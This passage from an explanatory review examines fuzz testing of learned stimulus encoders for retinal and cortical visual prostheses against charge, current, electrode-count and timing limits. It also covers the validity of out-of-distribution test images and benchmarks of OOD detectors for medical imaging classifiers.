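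Downing and colleagues label one cortical encoder's violations marginal if they are up to 5% over the limit, moderate from 5% to 30%, and catastrophic above 30%. The three examples are 27%, 20% and 17% over their limits, so all would be moderate. The labels are only illustrative, because the researchers say nobody knows clinically where the boundaries lie or what harm each level would cause.

The timing formula does not include the amplitude, so an electrode that is switched off can still break the timing limit if the encoder gives it a long duration and a high frequency. Unless the program skips such electrodes, some recorded violations would come from electrodes that deliver no current.

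The total-current formula adds up all the amplitudes as if every electrode fired at the same moment. Suppose the 100 electrodes carrying 70 µA each use 0.5 ms phases at 20 Hz, so that each is active for 1 ms in every 50 ms. A device that fired them in two groups of 50, one after the other, would never deliver more than 3.5 mA at once, half the 7 mA that the formula gives. The formula is therefore cautious for devices that don't fire all their electrodes together.

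An electrode counts as active if it carries any current above zero. An encoder with ReLU outputs can switch electrodes off completely, but a sigmoid output never reaches zero. A retinal encoder with sigmoid outputs would therefore have all 225 electrodes active on every image and always fail, even if most of them carried a thousandth of a microamp. To test such an encoder, a tester would have to count only electrodes above some small current.

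The article is also inconsistent about stimuli exactly at a limit. Under the formulas, 30 active cortical electrodes pass, but elsewhere the text treats a ratio of exactly 1 as a violation. This matters for electrode counts, which can easily equal the limit, but hardly for currents, which almost never do.

The cortical limits also overlap. If the encoders' maximum charge of 21.76 nC corresponds to the maximum of 128 µA that van der Grinten and colleagues used in one of their training runs, each phase lasts 0.17 ms, and the charge limit of 20.4 nC is equivalent to a current limit of 120 µA per electrode. Thirty electrodes at 120 µA carry exactly 3.6 mA, so a cortical stimulus could then exceed the total-current limit only if it also had too many active electrodes or too much charge on at least one. Adding up the violations of each type would count such a stimulus two or three times.

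### Charge and charge density

Downing and colleagues call their second limit a charge density limit, but the formula limits the charge itself. Charge density is charge divided by the electrode's surface area, so the same charge has a greater effect on a smaller electrode and the tissue next to it. The limit of 0.628 µC comes from the surgical manual of the Argus II, a retinal implant with 60 electrodes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2013. According to Downing and colleagues, the manual's figure reflects an FDA threshold for charge density and the size of the device's electrodes.

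The simulated implant is a different device. It has 225 electrodes spaced 400 µm apart, and the article does not give their diameter. If they are flat discs of diameter *d*, the density is

charge density = charge / (π*d*²/4)

Halving the diameter therefore quadruples the density. The table shows the charge density that the limit of 0.628 µC would produce on discs of different sizes, and how much charge each could carry at 1 mC/cm². Tests on platinum grey, the material of the Argus II electrodes, found short-term stimulation safe up to that density.

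| Electrode diameter | Density at 0.628 µC | Charge at 1 mC/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 µm | 8.0 mC/cm² | 0.08 µC |
| 200 µm | 2.0 mC/cm² | 0.31 µC |
| 300 µm | 0.9 mC/cm² | 0.71 µC |
| 400 µm | 0.5 mC/cm² | 1.26 µC |

Discs 400 µm wide would touch their neighbours, so the actual discs must be smaller and the charge density at the limit must be above 0.5 mC/cm². In some earlier work with electrodes that penetrate the cortex, researchers kept to 0.35 mC/cm² per phase to protect the tissue and avoid corroding the metal. By that standard, the limit would be too high for any disc that fits on the array.

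The manual's figure of 0.628 µC is puzzling even for the Argus II. The device's electrodes are 200 µm across, according to Retina Today's *Surgical Pearls for Implantation of the Argus II Retinal Prosthesis*, so that charge comes to 2 mC/cm², exactly twice the density in those tests. The figure might include both phases of the pulse, in which case the limit for a single phase would be 0.314 µC. This is only a guess from the numbers, but it would affect which outputs count as failures. A phase of 2 ms at 200 µA delivers 0.4 µC, which passes in the published test but would fail at 0.314 µC.

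Downing and colleagues tried reducing the limits by 10%, to allow for patients who need lower ones, and the ranking of the search strategies did not change. But 10% is much smaller than a possible factor of two, or of eight if the simulated electrodes are 100 µm wide. If the right limit is lower than 0.628 µC, the retinal tests missed some charge violations. The timing violations do not depend on electrode size.

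A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a density limit first and multiplying it by the electrode's area to get *ε*<sub>1</sub>. The value of *ε*<sub>1</sub> then changes whenever a redesign of the array changes that area.

### How well the limits are established

Only the charge limit directly concerns damage where the electrode meets the tissue. Downing and colleagues use the total-current limit to keep the hardware stable and stop current from spreading, and the electrode limit to reduce interference between electrodes and save power. They set the values from published research, FDA specifications and advice from clinical experts. The retinal limit of 100 active electrodes cannot come directly from the Argus II, which has only 60. The cortical values match those in human studies with the Utah array, a grid of needle-shaped electrodes, and the researchers describe them as conservative.

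There is little long-term evidence behind such limits. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Probable Benefit* for the Argus II cautions that the long-term effects of chronic stimulation are unknown and may include deterioration of the retina or optic nerve. Most of the animal tests checked the mechanical design and the surgery, using implants that delivered no current. In the final tests of working implants, three dogs received the original version and two received the improved one. Two of the original devices worked for the full six months, and surgeons removed the third after about three months. The tests of the improved version lasted four weeks. All five tests were mainly meant to show whether the device still worked after two weeks, rather than how much current a retina can tolerate.

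The manufacturer also ran electrode arrays in salt water at their maximum charge density, with ageing accelerated to the equivalent of 32 years. The electrical signal did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the electrodes last, but the test did not include retinal tissue.

The clinical trial found no retinal damage from excessive stimulation. The device's software enforced limits on stimulation, so this result is reassuring about levels within those limits but does not show how far above them damage would begin.

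The FDA's *Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) Guidance for Retinal Prostheses* (2013) recommends that manufacturers stimulate an animal's retina near the maximum for 24 hours and then examine the tissue under a microscope. It also recommends leaving a working implant in an animal for at least six months, but stimulation may be limited to the first two weeks and a short period before removal, whereas a person might use an implant every day for years. Manufacturers should report both the charge and the charge density per phase, so a real application would need the electrode size, which is missing from the simulation. The guidance is not binding and does not cover implants in the visual cortex.

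A stimulus slightly above the limit may therefore be harmless, while years of stimulation slightly below it may still cause harm. Staying within the limits also does not guarantee comfort, even in the short term. Every Argus II processing unit checks its output against the safety limits, but the FDA still warns users not to wear a unit programmed for someone else because it could cause discomfort from overstimulation. A developer could add each patient's comfort thresholds to the oracle.

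The four formulas also apply to only one stimulus at a time. They do not account for heat, the tissue's response over months, or the electrical resistance of the electrodes, which can change after implantation. Downing and colleagues propose adding such factors in later tests with real hardware. For now, the limits are best understood as agreed rules that the device must obey. An encoder that violates one has clearly failed as software, even when nobody can say what it would do to a patient.

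### Are failures on unfamiliar images defects?

A developer might object that a model was never meant to handle inputs unlike its training data. Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) raised this problem in *Cats are not fish*, when new testing tools were reporting thousands of errors. They argued that it was hard to tell whether these errors came from a flaw in the model or from a lack of training data for those inputs. They ran 451 experimental configurations on 42 networks with 1.2 million test inputs. Accounting for the training distribution in both testing and retraining gave results up to 21.5% better than retraining that ignored it.

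The training distribution is worth considering when choosing failures for retraining, but it does not settle which errors count as defects. Knowing whether an error comes from a flawed model or from missing data helps a developer decide what to fix, though a patient would receive the same pulse in either case.

Dola and colleagues measured how many generated tests were invalid. They trained a variational autoencoder on the same data as the network under test, then used a dataset of very different images to find the threshold of reconstruction quality that best separated familiar images from foreign ones. They counted any test below this threshold as invalid. Across three test generators, 42% of the tests were invalid on average, and in the worst case all of them were. Someone has to look through these images to decide which failures to take seriously, and Dola and colleagues feared that developers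 would stop using the tools.

They also showed that invalid tests can raise coverage. On LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons, the first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore reached a neuron coverage of 0.692, or 36 neurons. Adding the first 100 invalid tests raised it to 0.808, or 42 neurons. This is a single example, and the larger set contained twice as many tests, so another 100 valid images might have raised coverage too. With another generator, DLFuzz, the invalid tests covered no additional neurons. Still, the example is a good reason not to treat a high coverage score as proof of a good test. The measures that Downing and colleagues use could have the same problem, since an image that no camera could record can still fill an empty bin.

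The 42% figure depends on what "invalid" means. Dola and colleagues call an input invalid if it does not resemble the training data. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) reports that recent studies also call an input invalid when the training set under-represents it. Under this definition, an OOD failure can never be a defect, even if it happens on a street that the user walks along every day.

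### What people accept as valid

Riccio and Tonella tested the definition by asking people. They call an image valid if a human can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. They recruited 220 people online to judge images from five test generators, with two people judging each image, and discarded the images on which the two disagreed. They then compared these judgements with those of SelfOracle and of the validator that Dola and colleagues had used. The automatic validators agreed with people 78% of the time, but in some cases they were far apart:

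| Generator and dataset | Valid according to Dola and colleagues' method | Valid according to SelfOracle | Valid according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, handwritten digits | 37% | 85% | 100% |
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 35% | 35% | 81% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0% | 1% | 61% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 60% |

DLFuzz and DeepXplore often turned the black background of a digit slightly grey. The validators rejected many of these images because no training image had a grey background, but people could still read most of the digits. DeepJanus redrew colour photographs of house numbers as black-and-white outlines, with a similar result. So the 42% probably includes many images that a person would have accepted.

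The validators made the opposite mistake with Sinvad, which produces new pictures by changing the internal code of an image generator. Some of its pictures combined familiar textures into objects that made no sense, but the validators accepted everything because they could rebuild the textures. The 60% is based on very few pictures, because people agreed on only 10 of the 20.

An image can also be valid without showing a failure. Every test image in the study had made the classifier give an answer that differed from the seed's label, but on average only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed the original digit. People saw a different digit in the rest, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer. A current limit avoids this problem.

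Newer generators have not removed the need for human judges. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, first screened their images automatically and then had people check the ones that passed. People accepted between 44% and 80% of the handwritten digits, depending on the settings, and between 52% and 68% of small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The researchers could raise the share by moving the generator's internal code *w* towards its average value *w̄*:

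*w*′ = *w̄* + *ψ*(*w* − *w̄*)

With one search method, lowering *ψ* from 1 to 0.6 raised the number of accepted digits from 11 to 20 out of 25. But the accepted images also became more alike, and the average visual difference between them fell from 0.194 to 0.152. A tester who insists on typical images will miss some of the unusual ones that are most likely to reveal a fault.

Guo and colleagues report that testers commonly check validity by measuring how similar a mutant is to its seed, or by asking people whether they can recognise and label the image. Neither check quite fits a stimulus encoder, which does not label anything. A blurred picture from a head-mounted camera may be valid even if nobody can tell what it shows. It would be better to ask people whether such a camera could have taken the picture. Downing and colleagues do not report asking anyone this about the images that caused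 violations.

### When a harmful output matters

An encoder that delivers too much current has failed even if the image is OOD, because it can stay within the limit without understanding the image. People usually ignore OOD errors because the model has no reasonable way of knowing the right answer. That is a fair defence of a digit classifier that calls a kitchen a 4, but it does not excuse the encoder. Downing and colleagues make this point when they define safety by the outputs alone, whatever the type of input. Zhang and colleagues add that deployed networks often receive OOD inputs, so they include several kinds in their tests.

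An excessive output can hurt someone only if the device can receive the input that causes it. For example, an image might push the output over a limit only because each of the encoder's pixels contains strong independent noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Argus II camera records 510 × 492 pixels. If a processor shrinks its picture to the retinal encoder's 49 × 49 pixels, each encoder pixel averages about 104 camera pixels, which divides the standard deviation of independent noise by about √104, or 10. The noise in the camera's pixels would therefore need a standard deviation of about 2, but values between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so sensor noise cannot produce this image.

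Other inputs might cause the same violation as the test image. Gravel, leaves or a half-closed blind can create strong contrast at a similar scale, and a damaged cable could send the encoder frames that don't resemble any scene. A tester can check by showing the violating image, or a real scene like it, to the device's own camera and running the encoder on the result. If the violation disappears, the tester can make small changes to the captured image to see whether it returns. The patient settings need checking too, since a violation that occurs only with an impossible implant position will not affect any patient.

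The output also has to pass any safeguard between the encoder and the electrodes. The Argus II checks the total current and the largest charge per phase before it sends anything to the implant. If a learned encoder on a device with such a check produced the 7 mA stimulus, a working check would block it. The violation would still be a defect in the encoder, but it would not be evidence that the device can injure a patient. To show that, the tester would have to run the complete device and measure the current at the electrodes.

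A blocked stimulus can still affect the user. If the device scaled all 100 electrodes down from 70 to 60 µA to bring the total current to 6 mA, the scene would probably look somewhat dimmer. If it dropped the stimulus, that frame would be missing. Pulses that are too long for their cycle can also affect the user. The device can never deliver them as the encoder specified, so the direct risk is that the user sees the wrong thing or nothing at all, perhaps while crossing a road.

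## What the tests found in visual prosthesis encoders

Downing and colleagues checked nine encoders against these limits and found violations among both the retinal and the cortical ones. The six retinal encoders were the original learned encoder, a later version, and four variants of the later version meant to produce safer pulses. The three cortical encoders came from van der Grinten and colleagues. The researchers compared many ways of searching for violations, then used one of the best to compare the encoders.

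### Fifteen ways to search

Of the 15 search strategies, five used a coverage measure based on neurons, six used one based on the encoder's inputs or outputs, and four used none. Of those four, one mutated only the original seeds, one kept every mutant, one tried random images, and one, B-Local, made small changes to the seed with the most violations. The researchers ran each strategy from six seed sets and averaged the results over those sets and three simulated users.

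To give every strategy the same running time, they timed a single test with each one and set the number of tests to match:

tests = baseline tests × (time for one baseline test / time for one test with this strategy)

If a baseline test took 5 ms and measuring coverage added 15 ms, that strategy would get a quarter as many tests.

The researchers then put the number of violations on a common scale, did the same for diversity, and averaged the two scores with equal weight:

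score = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

This scale can make small differences look large. If the worst strategy found 10,000 violations and the best found 12,000, they would score 0 and 1 for violations, although the best found only 20% more.

The two output-based measures had the highest combined scores. VO-KMVP, which compares outputs with the safety limits, came first on the retinal encoders, and VO-KMOC, which tracks the range of each output, did so on the cortical ones.

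The researchers also scored the leading strategies with each limit lowered by 10% in turn. For the retinal encoders, the lowered limits were 0.565 µC of charge, 5.4 mA of total current and 90 active electrodes. The order of the strategies stayed the same. The table gives the range of combined scores over the three lowered limits. A score can exceed 1 because the scale comes from the tests with the original limits.

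| Strategy | Retinal encoders | Cortical encoders |
|---|---|---|
| VO-KMVP | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| VO-KMOC | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.93 to 1.01 |
| VO-KMVP-V (counts only ratios above the limits) | 0.58 to 0.62 | Not retested |
| Keep every mutant | Not retested | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Random images | 0.49 to 0.50 | Not retested |
| Ordinary neuron coverage | 0.32 | 0.40 to 0.41 |

Coverage guidance made little difference on the cortical encoders. Keeping every mutant scored almost as well as VO-KMVP, and the gap was only 0.005 with a lower total-current limit. This may be because most heavily altered images break some limit regardless of which mutants the fuzzer keeps. Coverage guidance mattered much more on the retinal encoders, where random images, the best strategy without coverage, scored only about half as much as VO-KMVP.

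The retinal scores also suggest that a fuzzer should keep some harmless mutants. VO-KMVP-V keeps a mutant only if it reaches a new range above a limit, and it scored well below VO-KMVP, which also keeps mutants that reach new safe ranges. A harmless mutant that brings an electrode from 30% to 80% of its limit might exceed the limit after a further mutation.

B-Local found the most violations, but they were the least varied. It scored 1.60 for violations and −0.78 for diversity on the retinal encoders, and 2.80 and −0.94 on the cortical ones. These scores fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because the researchers treated B-Local as an outlier and excluded it when they set the scale. They also left it out of their charts.

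If violations and diversity had equal weight, B-Local's combined score on the cortical encoders would be 0.93, about level with the two leading measures. If diversity had twice the weight of violations, the score would drop to 0.31. A tester who looked only at the combined score could therefore choose a strategy that keeps finding the same fault.

### What the ordinary test images missed

Testing the encoders on their own unaltered test images, as a developer normally would, revealed fewer violations than fuzzing did for both kinds of encoder. None of the 10,000 test images caused the retinal encoder to produce a physically impossible pulse.

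The ordinary images did reveal other violations. Downing and colleagues report diversity scores for them, which they could calculate only from images that broke a limit. They normally calculated these scores from random samples of 200 violations. If they did so here, at least 200 of the ordinary retinal tests failed, which would be 2% of the 10,000 images, or 0.7% of the tests if they ran every image for all three simulated users.

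A developer could therefore have learned that the retinal encoder was unsafe without fuzzing or any unfamiliar image. The ordinary test set is the same size as MNIST's, so these failures probably occurred on plain handwritten digits. Fuzzing revealed another kind of failure that the digits did not show.

Violations from the ordinary retinal images had less varied effects on the electrodes than those from any search strategy except B-Local. The images themselves were also less varied than those from four of the strategies, including VO-KMOC but not VO-KMVP. VO-KMVP had the best combined score on the retinal encoders because of the number of violations it found and the variety of their outputs.

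On the cortical encoders, the ordinary images that caused violations were quite varied, but the violations were less varied than with VO-KMVP or VO-KMOC. A large, varied test set can still produce mostly the same few kinds of stimulus.

### The retinal encoders, limit by limit

The researchers fuzzed all nine encoders with VO-KMVP under identical conditions to compare them. The original retinal encoder produced more than 500,000 timing and charge violations combined, so many that the researchers left it out of their chart.

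That number is hard to turn into a risk because it depends on how the researchers counted violations. A single stimulus can cause 450 violations by breaking both limits on each of the 225 electrodes. If the researchers counted every electrode separately, 1,112 stimuli would be enough to pass 500,000 violations, but it would take more than 250,000 stimuli if they counted each limit only once per stimulus.

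The later version did much better without any penalty for unsafe pulses. Its larger training set or its link between pulse duration and amplitude might explain the improvement, but the researchers did not test them separately.

The four variants go further. Two add a penalty on either pulse duration or frequency to the training objective, and a third penalises both. With a penalty on duration, for instance, training minimises

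picture error + *λ* × (sum of *p*<sub>*i*</sub>² over all electrodes)

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the duration on electrode *i* and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Doubling a duration quadruples its penalty, so training discourages long pulses but does not forbid them. The fourth variant clips the frequency at a fixed maximum.

Validation loss is the error on images that developers kept out of training, so lower is better. The table compares each variant with the later version.

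| Retinal encoder | Validation loss | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0500 | More than 500,000 for timing and charge combined |
| Later version | 0.0625 | Baseline for the rows below |
| With duration penalty | 0.0703 | Fewer for charge, more for total current |
| With frequency penalty | 0.0537 | Fewer overall |
| With both penalties | 0.0592 | Fewer for timing, more for charge |
| With frequency clipping | 0.0628 | Largest reduction for timing |

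The frequency penalty gave the best result, with fewer violations and a validation loss 14% below the baseline. Clipping the frequency left the loss almost unchanged. The duration penalty raised the loss by 12%, and Downing and colleagues conclude that it had limited effect on its own.

The duration penalty probably moved failures from one limit to another because a shorter pulse needs more current to have the same effect. Suppose 40 electrodes each carry 120 µA for 6 ms. Each delivers 0.72 µC, which exceeds the charge limit of 0.628 µC, but the total current of 4.8 mA is within the 6 mA limit. If the encoder shortens the pulses to 4 ms and raises the current to 155 µA per electrode, the charge falls below its limit, to 0.62 µC, but the total current rises above its limit, to 6.2 mA.

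The extra charge violations with both penalties may have a similar cause. Phosphene brightness in the simulation depends on amplitude and frequency, so an encoder that must use lower frequencies may raise the amplitude to compensate. If the amplitude rises by a larger factor than the duration falls, each pulse carries more charge.

With both penalties, the total number of violations still fell, but that does not necessarily make the encoder safer. Excess charge may damage tissue, whereas a device cannot deliver a pulse that is too long for its cycle. An encoder that produces 1,000 fewer impossible pulses but 400 more charge violations would have a lower total and might be more dangerous, so developers need a separate count for each type of violation.

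No retinal encoder exceeded the limit of 100 active electrodes. This is somewhat surprising, because one might expect a bright photograph to switch on most of the array. VO-KMVP also rewards the fuzzer for reaching new numbers of active electrodes, which should steer the search toward such cases. With at most 100 electrodes active, any total current above 6 mA meant an average of more than 60 µA per active electrode. The retinal encoders therefore seem to fail by sending too much current through a limited number of electrodes.

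### Does a better picture mean a safer encoder?

The original retinal encoder had the lowest validation loss of the six and by far the most violations. A developer who chose by loss alone would have picked it, although its loss may not be comparable with the others' because its training data was different.

Among the other five encoders, those with a lower loss, and therefore better pictures, tended to have fewer total-current violations but more charge violations.

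Five encoders are too few to establish either trend. They can be ordered in 120 ways, so even a perfect match between the order of their losses and the order of their violations would give a two-sided *p*-value of 2/120, or 0.017. Swapping two neighbouring encoders in one of those orders would raise the *p*-value to 0.083.

The comparison also includes only one trained network for each variant. Two networks with the same design and training data can behave differently on unfamiliar images, so some of the differences between variants may come from chance in training. To show that the frequency penalty caused the improvement, a researcher would have to train perhaps five encoders with it and five without, then compare the groups.

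The violation counts are good enough to show that one encoder is much worse than another, but not that it is, say, twice as dangerous, because they are not failure rates and the fuzzer takes a different path through each encoder.

### The cortical encoders

All three cortical encoders broke safety limits. They often activated too many electrodes and had more charge violations than the retinal encoders. They had fewer total-current violations, and no timing violations because their timing is fixed.

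| Cortical encoder | Validation loss | Effect on the number of active electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 0.074 | Baseline |
| Penalty for activating neighbouring electrodes | 0.083 | Fewer violations |
| Allows for current leaking between electrodes | 0.088 | Fewer violations |

Both variants reduced violations of the electrode limit but did not eliminate them, and their losses were 12% and 19% higher than the basic version's. The losses are only a rough guide to how much picture quality declined, because the last encoder was trained with a different assumption about how electrodes interact.

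The penalty on neighbouring electrodes also lowered the total current. By contrast, Downing and colleagues observed that encoders which modelled the spread of current tended to produce more unsafe amplitudes, so adding biological detail to the simulation does not guarantee a safer stimulus. Using fewer electrodes does not guarantee one either, because an encoder can still put too much current through some of them.

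### How far outputs exceeded the limits

For the basic cortical encoder and one simulated patient, the researchers also measured how serious the violations were. When the encoder exceeded the limit on total current or active electrodes, it did so more often by a small amount than by a large one.

Charge showed a different pattern, in which an electrode that exceeded the limit of 20.4 nC was more likely to be at the encoder's maximum than just over the limit. That maximum is 21.76 nC per electrode, 6.7% above the limit. A bounded output can produce this pattern because many different images push the electrode to the same maximum.

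The researchers call an excess of more than 5% moderate, which for charge means anything above 21.42 nC. Only the top quarter of the range between the limit and the encoder's maximum is above that threshold. The encoder's maximum is too low for a catastrophic charge violation, which would require an excess of more than 30%.

A developer could have predicted the problem by comparing the encoder's maximum with the limit. Fuzzing showed that the encoder reaches that maximum. If a patient's limit were 10% lower, at 18.36 nC, the same maximum would exceed it by 18.5%.

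The researchers did not publish a similar breakdown for the retinal encoders, where it would be more useful because the original retinal encoder's ReLU outputs have no upper limit. Its 500,000 violations might be mostly slight or mostly enormous, and the count alone does not show which.

### Photographs, mutations or more tests?

Fuzzing found impossible retinal pulses that the ordinary test images did not, but it differed from the ordinary tests in several ways. It could have found the extra pulses because of the photographs, the mutations, the coverage guidance that let changes build up, or a larger number of tests.

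Testing more ordinary digits could be enough to find impossible pulses, without using photographs or mutated images. If one ordinary digit in 20,000 led to an impossible pulse, a set of 10,000 digits would contain no such image 61% of the time, while a set of 200,000 would contain about ten.

Guiding the search helped with some coverage measures but not others. On the retinal encoders, VO-KMVP and VO-KMOC scored much higher than random images, the best unguided strategy, while ordinary neuron coverage scored lower than random images. The scores combine all the limits, so it is unclear from them whether the unguided strategies found impossible pulses.

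Without running new tests, the researchers could split each published average into its three runs from training images and its three from ImageNet photographs. If impossible pulses appeared only in the ImageNet runs, that would strongly suggest that the photographs matter, but it would not show whether the unaltered photographs produced such pulses.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

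A better experiment would use both kinds of image, with and without mutation, and run the same number of tests in each condition. For an encoder trained on digits, a tester could take 10,000 unseen digits and 10,000 ImageNet photographs, all on the same brightness scale, and run each image through the encoder once unaltered and once after a single random mutation. Each of the four conditions would then have 10,000 tests, each on a different image.

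The following numbers are invented to show how to interpret the result.

| Images that lead to an impossible pulse, out of 10,000 | Unaltered | After one mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 4 |
| Photographs | 12 | 30 |

In this example, switching from digits to photographs adds 12 failures, and mutating the digits adds 4. If the two effects just added up, the mutated photographs would have 16 failures. They have 30, so the other 14 come from combining the two changes. A tester who used only unaltered photographs or only mutated digits would miss most of the failures.

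If instead both sets of unaltered images had no failures and both sets of mutated images had 30, the photographs would have caused no additional failures, and the developer should investigate the mutations.

With 10,000 images in each condition, 12 failures in one and none in the other would be convincing evidence of a difference, but 4 and none could be chance. The two-sided *p*-value falls below 0.05 only when there are at least 6 failures in one condition and none in the other. The tester should also count violations of each limit separately, since photographs might cause more total-current violations without affecting pulse timing.

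Measuring the effect of coverage guidance requires longer searches. From each kind of seed, the tester would run one search that keeps mutants with new coverage and another that keeps the same number of mutants, chosen at random. Both searches should run the same number of tests, because in equal time the random search would run more, since it doesn't have to calculate coverage.

The images within one search are related, so each search counts as a single result. With four seed sets of each kind, there are 70 ways to divide the eight results into two groups of four. If every ImageNet search found more violations than every digit search, the two-sided *p*-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03. The published study used three sets of each kind, so one more of each would be enough to detect such a consistent difference.

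### From simulation to patients

All these tests used simulated patients, and no electrode delivered any current. The violations do not depend on how accurately the simulation predicts what a person would see, because the program checks the encoder's output directly, for example, whether the current it specifies exceeds a 6 mA limit.

The choice of simulated patients matters because the retinal encoder takes 13 patient parameters, and three patients cover very few of the possible combinations. The fuzzer mutated only the images, not these parameters. An encoder that passes for all three patients might still fail for someone whose implant sits at a different angle.

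Outside simulation, researchers have used a learned model to design stimulation for a blind volunteer with temporary implants. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Brings Bionic Eye Research into Focus* (2026) reports that the model gave researchers better control over how neurons responded and helped predict what the participant perceived. This model was not one of the nine encoders in the fuzzing study, so those results do not show whether it would stay within its limits on unfamiliar images.

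No one appears to have independently replicated the fuzzing results yet. The closest later work, Lee's *Stress-Based Assessment of Bio-Inspired Phosphene Vision Encoding* (2026), tested different encoders. It compared four ways of turning images into simulated phosphenes, using handwritten letters and photographs of everyday scenes. Lee degraded the images in controlled steps and measured recognition accuracy and a simplified proxy for the safety burden.

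Accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict how an encoder behaved under stress, and accuracy was only loosely related to the safety measure. This broadly agrees with what Downing and colleagues found for validation loss. One encoder, which produces sparse stimulation, achieved competitive accuracy with a safety burden close to zero, so accuracy and safety do not always conflict.

Lee ran each set-up only once and cautions that the safety measure does not represent physiological or clinical safety. The training and test images came from the same two collections, so the study does not show whether photographs would cause new failures in an encoder trained on letters.

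## What unfamiliar inputs reveal in other medical and assistive models

Most medical models output a diagnosis or a measurement rather than an electrical current, and a wrong result usually looks no different from a correct one. Researchers who give these models unfamiliar images have therefore often tested out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, to see whether the device could flag such an image and withhold its result.

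The results depend on how the image differs from the training data. A classifier that checks chest X-rays for lung disease might receive an unrelated image, such as a knee X-ray or a photograph of a cat. It might also receive chest X-rays from a new hospital whose scanner wasn't represented in its training data, or an ordinary chest X-ray of a patient with a disease missing from that data. A radiologist would spot the knee X-ray at once, but the disease is much harder for both radiologists and software to notice.

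### Three classifiers and 24 detectors

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained three classifiers. The first sorts small patches from tumour slides into dividing cells, cells that only appear to be dividing, and everything else. The second names the surgical instrument in video frames of gallbladder operations. The third separates brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of cognitively normal people. On familiar test images, their F1-scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms on a scale up to 100, were 82, 80 and 74.

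The researchers then ran 24 detectors on images that differed from each classifier's training data. These detectors need no retraining of the classifier. Each one uses the classifier's outputs or internal values to calculate how foreign an image seems. The main measure of success was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple meaning:

AUROC = probability that a random foreign image gets a higher foreignness score than a random familiar one

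Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%. A score below 50% means the detector tends to rate familiar images as more foreign than unfamiliar ones.

The table compares three of the detectors. MSP flags an image when the classifier's highest probability is low. ViM combines the classifier's outputs with features from a late layer. MDSEns measures how far an image lies from the training images at several layers, including early ones.

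| Classifier | What changed | MSP | ViM | MDSEns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | Scanner | 53.4% | 59.7% | 99.2% |
| Tumour cells | Tumour type, usually with other changes | 55.9% | 62.7% | 91.8% |
| Tumour cells | Cells from unrelated medical tests | 80.9% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Instruments | Smoke in the picture | 32.0% | 72.4% | 65.1% |
| Instruments | Different instruments and operations | 50.2% | 81.1% | 97.1% |
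| Instruments | Bowel polyps and eye surgery | 32.5% | 55.3% | 98.5% |
| Brain scans | Scanner or type of MRI scan | 37.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Brain scans | Strokes, tumours, or CT instead of MRI | 53.5% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Brain scans | Hearts and abdomens | 78.5% | 100% | 100% |

MSP depends on the classifier being less confident about foreign images, but it was often more confident about them. When the instrument classifier chose the label "grasper", its average probability was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic kidney operations on pigs. Gutbrod and colleagues suspect that the classifier tends to use "grasper" for any instrument that does not clearly fit another label. A hospital that reviewed only the low-confidence answers would not check most of these pig frames.

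The instrument classifier was also very confident that pictures of bowel polyps contained no instrument, which is probably right for most of them. This confidence still lowers MSP's AUROC, which measures how well a detector recognises foreign images, not whether the classifier gets them wrong.

A detector's performance on ordinary photographs also did not reliably predict its performance on medical images. Methods that use the classifier's outputs did better than methods that use its internal features on ImageNet, but worse on medical images. One possible reason is that medical images vary less. The standard deviation of pixel brightness was about 0.15 in the tumour and instrument datasets, compared with 0.23 in ImageNet. A developer who chooses a detector by its ranking on photographs may therefore choose one that works poorly on medical images.

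### New scanners are easier to notice than new diseases

MDSEns has the best scores in the table, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading. The early layers of a network respond to simple features such as edges and colours, which change with the scanner or stain. MDSEns almost perfectly separated the training data from a set of tumour images that differed in species, cell type, scanner and institution. Its performance dropped sharply on another set that differed only in cell type.

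MDSEns also requires examples of foreign images to set the weight of each layer. The researchers tuned the detectors on part of the same foreign datasets they later used for testing. A developer cannot do this for a kind of image that nobody expects.

The very high scores on brain scans may have a similar explanation. The scans with strokes and tumours came from separate collections, so a detector could have recognised the collection rather than the disease. The researchers reduced this risk by processing the stroke scans in the same way as the training scans, but the scans still came from different scanners.

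Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) largely avoid this problem in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*. They trained a classifier on frontal chest X-rays with 10 of the 14 findings in a public collection and held back X-rays showing enlarged hearts, nodules, masses or collapsed lungs for testing. As Ahmed and Courville recommend, the held-back X-rays came from the same collection as the training images, so little except the disease could distinguish them.

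They also tested the detectors on unrelated images, including handwritten digits, random noise and X-rays of limbs, and on chest X-rays that were taken from the wrong side or showed children. They repeated the experiment with side-view chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. To make the test realistic, they trained each detector on a few kinds of unfamiliar image and tested it on others.

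Many detectors performed adequately on the unrelated and incorrectly taken images, except on tissue slides. On the unseen chest diseases, no detector was significantly more accurate than chance across all repeated trials, for either frontal or side views.

### Comparing each image with the training data

The detectors in that study date from 2020 or earlier. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach and trains a small network to tell one new image apart from all the training images. If this takes only a few rounds of training, the new image probably comes from outside the training data, whereas an image that takes many rounds closely resembles the training images. Training stops when the network has classified the new image correctly five times in a row and gets at least 85% of the training images right.

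A hospital rarely has access to the training data, because of its size or for legal and privacy reasons. In DIsoN, the hospital therefore trains one copy of the network on its new image while the developer trains another on the original data. They exchange only the network's weights and combine them after each round:

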